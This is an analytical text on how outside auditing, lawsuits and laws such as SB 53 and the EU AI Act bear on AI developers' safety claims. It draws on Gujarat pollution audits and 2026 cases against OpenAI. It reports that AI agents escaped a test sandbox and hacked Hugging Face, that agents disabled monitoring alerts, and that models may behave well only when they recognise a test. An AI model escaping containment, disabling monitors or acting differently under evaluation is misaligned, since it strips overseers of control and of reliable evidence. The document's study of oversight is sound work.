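The auditor's pay should not depend on the verdict. In 2008, the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay for ratings in advance. In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying in advance removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but agencies must also publish every rating an issuer requests, because issuers could otherwise hide the ones they dislike. An agency that has already been paid may put less effort into getting the rating right, so someone has to oversee its methods.

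Making buyers pay instead would reduce the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that it could destroy the market for ratings. Each buyer may wait for somebody else to pay, as with the product tests discussed earlier. The central fund in Gujarat avoided both problems, but the research project paid for it, and a permanent scheme would need a fee or a tax.

Who picks the auditor also matters. A plant that chooses its own can look for a lenient one, so auditors profit from a reputation for leniency even if the fee is fixed. Assigning auditors at random removes that advantage. Random assignment is harder to arrange where auditors need a long time to understand the client's business, as in finance, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year there. In every market they knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired its auditor directly, so there is little evidence on how assignment works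 outside their experiment.

Random assignment and fixed pay still leave room for bribes, so someone must check the auditors. If back-checks cover one audit in five, an auditor who takes 20,000 rupees for a false report gains on average unless getting caught costs him more than 100,000. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep misreporting. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of a real audit. Back-checkers could also be corrupted in time, and two years may be too short to see it.

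Most of the evidence on how detailed a published grade should be is theoretical. A pass mark suits a voluntary scheme whose main purpose is to keep out dangerous products. A compulsory scheme can publish exact results, since sellers cannot avoid a bad grade by not taking part. But exact results still need to be checked. Auditors in Gujarat reported exact concentrations for each pollutant, and many of them had made the numbers up.

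## What AI developers claim about safety, and what a false claim costs them

AI developers mostly test their own models and publish their own conclusions. Their safety claims (published statements about a model's risks or the company's safety practices) fall into four kinds, which differ in whether a buyer can ever find out that a claim was false.

| Kind of claim | Can a buyer check it before paying? | Can a buyer check it through use? |
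|---|---|---|
| Test results | Sometimes, if there is a free version | Partly, with thousands of trials |
| Judgements that a model is below a danger threshold | No | Almost never |
| Promises about future conduct | No | Only when the time comes to keep them |
| Descriptions of internal practice | No | No |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, worked on its models' behaviour in late 2025 with more than 170 mental health experts. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, which draws on information from the company, reports "measurable reductions in inappropriate responses during sensitive interactions". Anyone can test this kind of claim by sending ChatGPT distressing messages and counting the bad replies, but the test may need to be very large. If bad replies fell from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, a tester would need about 47,000 conversations with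 each version to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The old version may no longer be available, and the tester wouldn't know which other tests the company had run but not reported.

Developers also judge whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, its own system for classifying risks. The framework required special safeguards for such models. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one "did not demonstrate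 long-range autonomy capabilities".

OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

A buyer cannot test the developer's judgement about safety by using the model, because a year without a catastrophe is likely even if that judgement was wrong.

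Promises are often too vague for anyone to prove that the developer broke them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI responded that it was "investing significantly more" to "more quickly intervene on misaligned behavior". In the passages the newspaper quotes, OpenAI gives no amount or deadline.

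Descriptions of internal practice are the hardest claims to check. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process", but buyers can't tell how thorough that process was by using the model. Usually only an employee, an investigator or an accident can show that such a claim is false, and the accident may surprise the developer too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack days later, from Hugging Face.

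### What an unenforced promise is worth

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge in February 2026.

A developer can keep a pledge like this at almost no cost while its safeguards keep up with its models. The pledge's value to everyone else depends on whether the developer will still pause when pausing is expensive. Suppose that a developer will keep its pledge only if pausing costs less than breaking it, and that a pause is equally likely to cost any amount between nothing and $10 billion. If breaking the pledge would cost the developer $1 billion in goodwill, it will keep the pledge 10% of the time. Adding a $3 billion fine would raise this to 40%.

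Outsiders should assume that a developer will keep an unenforced pledge to pause only when it would lose little by pausing. The pauses that matter most for safety would probably set the developer back a lot, because its model would be powerful and its rivals close behind. The developer may then have a respectable reason to drop its pledge, for instance if a pause would only hand the lead to a less careful company. But people who relied on the pledge needed to know in advance whether the developer would drop it for that reason.

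A law against false statements does little to stop a developer from withdrawing a safety promise. The promise was not a lie if the developer intended to keep it, and a developer that withdraws it openly deceives nobody about its current policy.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore be penalized for secretly breaking its own rules but not for openly relaxing them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum standard because developers can adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed.

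### Where the models fit badly

The economic models in the earlier sections mostly rely on accurately informed buyers to protect people. But much of the harm from AI could fall on people who buy nothing. Suppose an AI system is worth 100 more to a buyer than it costs her, and exposes her to an expected harm of 1 and everyone else to an expected harm of 500. She will buy it even if the developer tells her all of this. Honest claims would help the others only if they led someone besides the buyer, such as a regulator, to step in.

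Another assumption in the economic models is that the danger comes from the product being sold. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the AI models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them from models it is still training and experimenting with. If that is right, customers could test the released models for years without learning anything about the risk from the unreleased ones.

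AI developers also direct safety claims at investors and governments. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI attributes the company's rise in value, from about $17 billion to over $850 billion in less than four years, to "a web of deceit". This is one side's accusation, but a reputation for safety could plausibly reassure investors and convince legislators that new rules are unnecessary.

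This matters because in Rhodes and Wilson's model, buyers' doubt keeps some low-quality sellers honest at moderate penalties. In the numerical example, half of the low-quality sellers lie when the expected penalty is 0.75. Suppose that a lie also earns 0.3 from an audience that never doubts it. The penalty below which all of them lie then rises by 0.3 to about 0.82, and the penalty above which none lie rises by the same amount to about 1.55. At a penalty of 0.75, every low-quality seller now lies.

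A developer may not know whether its claim is true. OpenAI's judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex resembles a claim by Corts's confident seller, who has not run a conclusive test, more than a deliberate lie. Corts's remedy is to penalise claims made without adequate evidence. This is harder to apply to AI, because no conclusive test for long-range autonomy existed and experts disagreed about how to interpret the substitutes.

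### Fines in California and Europe

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, these developers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks.

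The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health falls outside this definition.

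The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Sincerity alone therefore does not protect a developer, and one that has run no tests would struggle to show that its confidence was reasonable. This makes the exemption somewhat like a weak substantiation rule. It also protects a careful developer whose judgement turns out to be wrong. OpenAI could invoke it for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the company denies breaking the law. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

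The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but does not face this penalty. Changes to the bill included cutting the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and adding the exemption for good-faith statements, according to a California Assembly analysis.

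The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, a provider of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article covers breaches of the Act's duties and misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information. A developer that repeats a false claim in answer to such a request risks the fine, though making the claim to customers is not enough by itself.

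This table compares the two maximum penalties at different revenues, treating one euro as one dollar. The revenues are illustrative, but SB 53's penalty applies only above $500 million in revenue.

| Developer's annual revenue | SB 53 maximum for one violation, as a share of revenue | Article 101 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | $15 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | $150 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | $600 million |
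| $50 billion | 0.002% | $1.5 billion |

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Even if California caught every false statement, a $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than that to the developer. The European maximum grows with the company, so it doesn't become a weaker deterrent as the market grows, as a fixed cap does. But a regulator may impose much less than the maximum.

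### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

American states have mostly relied on older and broader laws against deceiving consumers. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state's Attorney General quotes the company's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and alleges that using ChatGPT can lead to self-harm, cognitive decline and behavioural addiction in teenagers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

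Florida also objects to advertisements that present ChatGPT as reliable without mentioning that it makes mistakes. It cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. Users can discover many such errors, so reliability is at least partly an experience quality. Safety for teenagers is closer to a credence quality, because a parent whose child seems fine cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or the child was never at risk.

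In its fraudulent misrepresentation claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that its safety claim was false, and that people relied on it when deciding whether to use ChatGPT. This reliance would be hard to show under pooling, where rational buyers ignore safety claims because every seller makes them. Florida also argues, under its deceptive practices law, that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. OpenAI might answer that "helps keep teens safe" is too vague to be false, a defence that has worked for some makers of child car seats and failed for others.

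Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana followed with lawsuits on 14 October, each in its own state court. The states all allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They also allege that the design encourages emotional dependence and reinforces delusions, according to TheWrap. They want financial penalties and changes to the company's safety practices. Arkansas also wants to restrict tests of advanced AI, and the development of models that improve themselves, until OpenAI adds more safeguards.

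According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

Texas also sued in October, under its own consumer protection law. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable although the product was undertrained and lacked adequate guardrails. OpenAI told Fox 7 Austin that it had worked with experts to "mitigate risks and build additional safeguards", and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

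California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns what OpenAI said about its internal practice. The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, objects to several assurances, which he paraphrases in the introduction to his complaint:

- that OpenAI put appropriate safeguards in place throughout the development of its products
- that it robustly monitored its models
- that it tested them in sandboxes, or isolated environments, secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage
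- that it conducted its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight

Bonta alleges that these statements misled customers and the public. He says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

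Some of these assurances are easier to disprove than others. An escape shows that a sandbox was not secure enough, but "robust" monitoring has no fixed meaning. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that organisations including the testing nonprofit METR testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A company that does this might sincerely call its monitoring robust, while a customer might assume that engineers do the watching.

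California sued under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. Bonta may prefer the older laws because they do not require him to show a catastrophic risk and they let him ask for more than a capped fine. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a court order to change the company's practices, and any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

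OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and would continue to work with the attorney general. The states still have to prove their allegations, and no court had ruled on California's allegations when IBTimes UK described the case.

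The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said about its safety. A developer that openly admitted its sandbox was weak could face the same claim after the same attack. An estimate of the penalties for lying should therefore include only those that an honest developer with equally poor safeguards would have avoided.

### An estimate of the expected penalty

The cost of the state lawsuits depends on how courts count violations. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 per willful violation. OpenAI could owe at most $100,000 if ten false statements count as ten violations, or $10 billion if each of one million misled users counts as one. At California's figure of $2,500 per violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counts as a violation, or $2.5 billion if each of a million users does.

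Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could earn an extra $200 million from a false safety claim. The next table compares that gain with what the developer would lose if someone proved the claim false. The losses include the penalty for one violation of SB 53, the maximum fine under Article 101, and a guess of $500 million for state penalties and settlements. They also include a 1% fall in the developer's value, assuming it is worth $850 billion, Florida's figure for OpenAI's value.

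| Consequence | Loss if caught | Expected penalty if the chance of getting caught is 10% | Chance of getting caught that would deter the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalty | $1 million | $0.1 million | none is high enough |
| State penalties and settlements | $500 million | $50 million | 40% |
| Article 101 fine | $600 million | $60 million | 33% |
| All three legal penalties | $1.1 billion | $110 million | 18% |
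| Lost trust | $8.5 billion | $850 million | 2.4% |

On these assumptions, with a 10% chance of getting caught, the law alone would not deter the lie, but investors' loss of trust easily would. However, the figure for lost trust has the least evidence behind it. If the company's value fell by only 0.01%, the expected penalty from lost trust would be $8.5 million, and lying would be profitable.

The loss may be small. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters has little personal reason to stop using it because OpenAI's agents hacked another company. If customers think every developer has the same problem, as OpenAI suggests, they will also see no better alternative. Businesses that connect AI agents to their own computer systems face more risk and may react more strongly. If OpenAI's value did fall, part of the fall would come from the news that its models were dangerous, which would have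 hurt an honest developer too.

A court order could cost a developer more than any fine. A three-month delay to a product that earns $5 billion a year would mean $1.25 billion in lost revenue. Like the nuisance claim, however, an order to stop unsafe testing mainly punishes the developer for the testing rather than for any false claim about it.

The chance of getting caught is as uncertain as the losses. Employees know things that customers cannot find out, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they can now report large developers that make materially false statements about their frameworks. The California Assembly analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from this protection. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the full versions for five years, which could help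 a later investigation.

Other parts of SB 53 limit what buyers can learn. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report many of its 80 or so losses of control. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymous. Buyers will learn that an incident happened but not which developer was responsible, so any loss of trust will fall partly on other developers.

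### Why developers publish bad news

Developers publish a surprising amount of bad news about their own models. OpenAI itself rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" risk and called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". In early October 2026, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press.

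Some of these disclosures hardly go against the company's interest. A model that could help hackers is also very good at coding, so a company that reports a high risk rating is also advertising the model's ability. Admitting that monitoring failed has no such benefit, and it contradicts what the company wants customers to believe.

The law partly explains why developers publish safety information. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results, by the time it releases a new frontier model. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the legislators acknowledge that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not always with enough detail, so the law cannot have started that practice. It may discourage candour outside the compulsory documents, since a company that avoids discussing catastrophic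 risk in interviews and blog posts cannot make a misleading statement about it there.

The best-known disclosure is OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have announced it at any time. Even a secretive developer would probably have disclosed it then, so the announcement is little evidence of how candid OpenAI is.

Disclosing an incident is stronger evidence of a developer's candor when outsiders didn't already know about it. Suppose that half of all developers are candid and publish every incident, while the other half publish every incident that outsiders already know about but only one in ten of the rest. If a developer publishes an incident that outsiders already knew about, the chance that it is candid stays at 50%. If it publishes one they didn't know about, the chance rises to 91%.

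The October report on disabled monitoring looks more like the second case, and it is the best evidence here that OpenAI cares about a reputation for honesty. But California was investigating when OpenAI published it, and the company had reason to expect the facts to come out anyway.

A developer can also earn a reputation for candour by publishing only some of its incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the complaint quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI instead supplied publicly available information, blog posts and redacted descriptions of selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and shared information. If the allegation is true, the incidents OpenAI published are like the published test passes discussed earlier, from which readers can learn little unless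 they know the total. Someone who had read detailed reports of four incidents might have thought they had seen most of them, when there were more than 80.

The lawsuits may lead developers to publish less. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports about disabled monitoring and hard-to-supervise models as evidence against the company. If only developers that publish their failures get sued, more developers will keep quiet about theirs. Courts and regulators could reduce this effect by punishing developers less for problems they report before anyone else finds them, while keeping the full penalty for claims they knew were false.

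## Independent audits of AI developers' safety claims

Customers cannot see a developer's test records, its monitoring logs or the models it runs only internally. An outside auditor could, with the developer's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors might use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare their practices with relevant standards. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also have an interest in seeing more of it.

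### Why careful developers lose out

Brundage and colleagues argue that careless AI developers can make safety claims similar to those of careful developers while spending less on safety. This is Akerlof's argument about used cars, with safety work in place of the car's quality.

Suppose customers would pay 100 for a model they knew was safe and 60 for one they knew was unsafe. If half of all models are safe and customers cannot tell which, they pay 80 for any model. A developer who spends 30 on safety keeps 50, and one who spends nothing keeps 80. An accurate audit that cost 5 would let the careful developer charge 100 and keep 65, while the careless one would get 60. If the audit cost more than 10, the careful developer would earn more by spending nothing on safety or the audit.

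The example assumes that customers will pay 40 extra for safety. If most of the harm would fall on other people, customers might pay only 10 extra, and no audit could make it worthwhile to spend 30 on safety. Brundage and colleagues accept that markets may not be enough, because some developers sell little to businesses and some may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They also warn that if only some developers accept audits, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public is still exposed to the rest. They suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

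### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, some internal information | One system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
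| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, data and relevant communications | The company has no large undisclosed training runs, and most concealment would come to light | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
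| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company is complying, even if it would cheat given the chance | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the first two levels, the auditor looks mainly for mistakes and negligence. A level 2 auditor can catch a developer that published only its best test results, but still assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving auditors. Level 4 is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

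Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers (those whose models are no more than a year behind the best) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026, they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. An auditor at these levels has to know that nothing important is missing from the evidence, and even small actions can matter a great deal. For example, an employee can switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a data centre on a USB stick.

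Auditors could look for missing evidence by accounting for all of a company's computing power and checking that none went into undisclosed training. This is technically hard, and it would not reveal the USB stick. Auditors also need ways to examine valuable secrets without being able to leak them. Researchers have tested secure computing environments for this purpose, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

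### Money, choice and oversight

The Gujarat experiment changed who paid pollution auditors, who chose them and who checked their work. Judged by those three changes, the parts of the proposal that are feasible now are its weakest.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on the verdict. They recognise that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They would let a developer pay its own auditor at levels 1 and 2, but from level 3 upwards the money must come from someone else. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

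The small number of frontier developers adds to the problem. In other industries, getting more than 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client can count as a threat to an auditor's independence. An auditor specializing in AI with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts and public disclosure of conflicts of interest. At Level 4, they also recommend several independently selected audit teams. Standard contracts make lenient terms harder to negotiate, but a developer can still look for an auditor who will apply them leniently.

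The proposal is stronger on who checks the auditors. It includes an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at Enron. The body could accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. Until governments create such a body, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for independent reviews of audit quality.

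The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusion, so an audit can have a high level and still find that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Buyers therefore need to see the conclusion as well as the level. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing both, along with what the audit covered, and giving the full report to the company's board. Buyers would learn more from published conclusions than from a pass or fail, but would find it harder to compare developers unless auditors applied the same criteria, and no sufficiently detailed criteria existed when the paper appeared.

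### What outside evaluators can do now

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than ordinary customers did. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents developers publish with new models, often omitted the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had deeper access in some cases, and developers fixed safety problems that the institutes found before release.

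METR has had some of the deepest access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and Brundage and colleagues count its 2025 review of one among the first level 1 audits.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. This supports Brundage and colleagues' concern about completeness, because investigators who left after two days would have seen less of the evidence.

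In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

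The arrangement with METR is more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received office space, company computers and access to internal systems. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may remove certain information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. METR can then tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have weaker rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

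OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only the access its task requires. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain type. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than an audit.

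No law requires any of this. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary too, although President Trump called it "morally binding". It lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but, as Reuters reports, contains nothing about how to carry it out.

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No law requires it | METR's reports, with limited redactions |
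| Lowest tier of evaluators at Anthropic | No law requires it | Only what Anthropic permits |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No law requires it | Two reports, with confidential information redacted |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The accord does not settle this |

State legislation could require audits instead of leaving developers to decide whether to permit them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Two bills were introduced in California in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would let private bodies approved by the state certify developers who apply, and give certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and regulate their conduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would require a developer to hire an auditor.

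The value of a compulsory audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. Where developers write their own safety policies, as under SB 53, an auditor could truthfully certify that a developer had followed a weak one. Rewarding developers for audits with protection from lawsuits is also risky. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. It would reduce the expected penalty for a false claim without making the claim much easier to check.

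### Models that behave differently when tested

An AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main reasons that testing a finished model is not enough.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 100 but always behaves well when it recognises a test. An auditor gives it 1,000 test tasks. If the model never recognises a test, the auditor will see about ten cases of misbehaviour and is practically certain to see at least one. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the auditor has a 90% chance of seeing none. The auditor would then need 100 times as many tests of the same kind to see about ten cases.

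Auditors can instead examine what models did when nobody was testing them. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* recommends that outsiders assess the whole training run, including earlier versions of the model, the behaviour that training rewarded and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo's work at OpenAI will also cover models' behaviour during internal use. Auditors need access to internal records for this. A developer that shares only its finished model gives them the evidence that a model can most easily distort if it recognises it is being tested.

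Developers can spoil tests by training on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers agree not to keep or train on an auditor's questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors can hide distinctive text in the questions and later check whether a new model has learned it.

### Risks before release and verdicts that expire

Many dangers arise before customers get a model. Apollo Research argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's controls, including how well its monitoring covers every place it runs the model.

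Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who looks only at the main product may assess it correctly but miss an internal version with fewer safeguards. Two systems that are each safe alone may be dangerous when connected. A company may also protect its product well against hackers but guard the model's weights poorly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards.

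Even a correct audit verdict can soon be out of date. Developers often change models, filters and instructions, and a model may become riskier when they give it a new tool. If each week brings a 5% chance of a change that invalidates an audit, the verdict has about a 49% chance of still holding after 14 weeks and a 7% chance after a year. At that rate, annual audits like those planned in Illinois would leave buyers relying on an outdated verdict for much of the year, unless something triggered a new review.

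Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, examine new releases and accidents as they occur, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. It is difficult to decide which changes matter. Buyers would learn to ignore cancellations if every small update caused one, but a developer allowed to decide for itself would have a reason to call most changes small.

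### Secrets an auditor cannot publish

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave the public an unusual look at a developer's internal progress. METR did this work separately from the embedded team, with about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was a large part of the reason.

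METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, a check that customers could not have made by using Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

But readers cannot check METR's conclusion either. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the danger that the report was about. That argument is reasonable, but it would also suit a company with something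 to hide. Outsiders cannot tell from the published version whether Anthropic had something to hide, but a second auditor with the same access could.

The report is some evidence that developers will tolerate unwelcome findings, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like hearing that a company is progressing faster than it had admitted. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards did not work would be a harder test.

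Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be left out, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers can then treat the refusal as bad news, as in unravelling, though it reveals less if OpenAI also refuses for innocent reasons.

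Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. CNBC quotes one of them as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whichever account is correct, that fear would make it harder for auditors to learn what employees know.

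### When AI agents advertise to one another

The buyer of an AI service may be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence. Agents can now find other agents in public directories and hand work to them. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) studies what happens when the directories accept each agent's description of its own skills without checking it.

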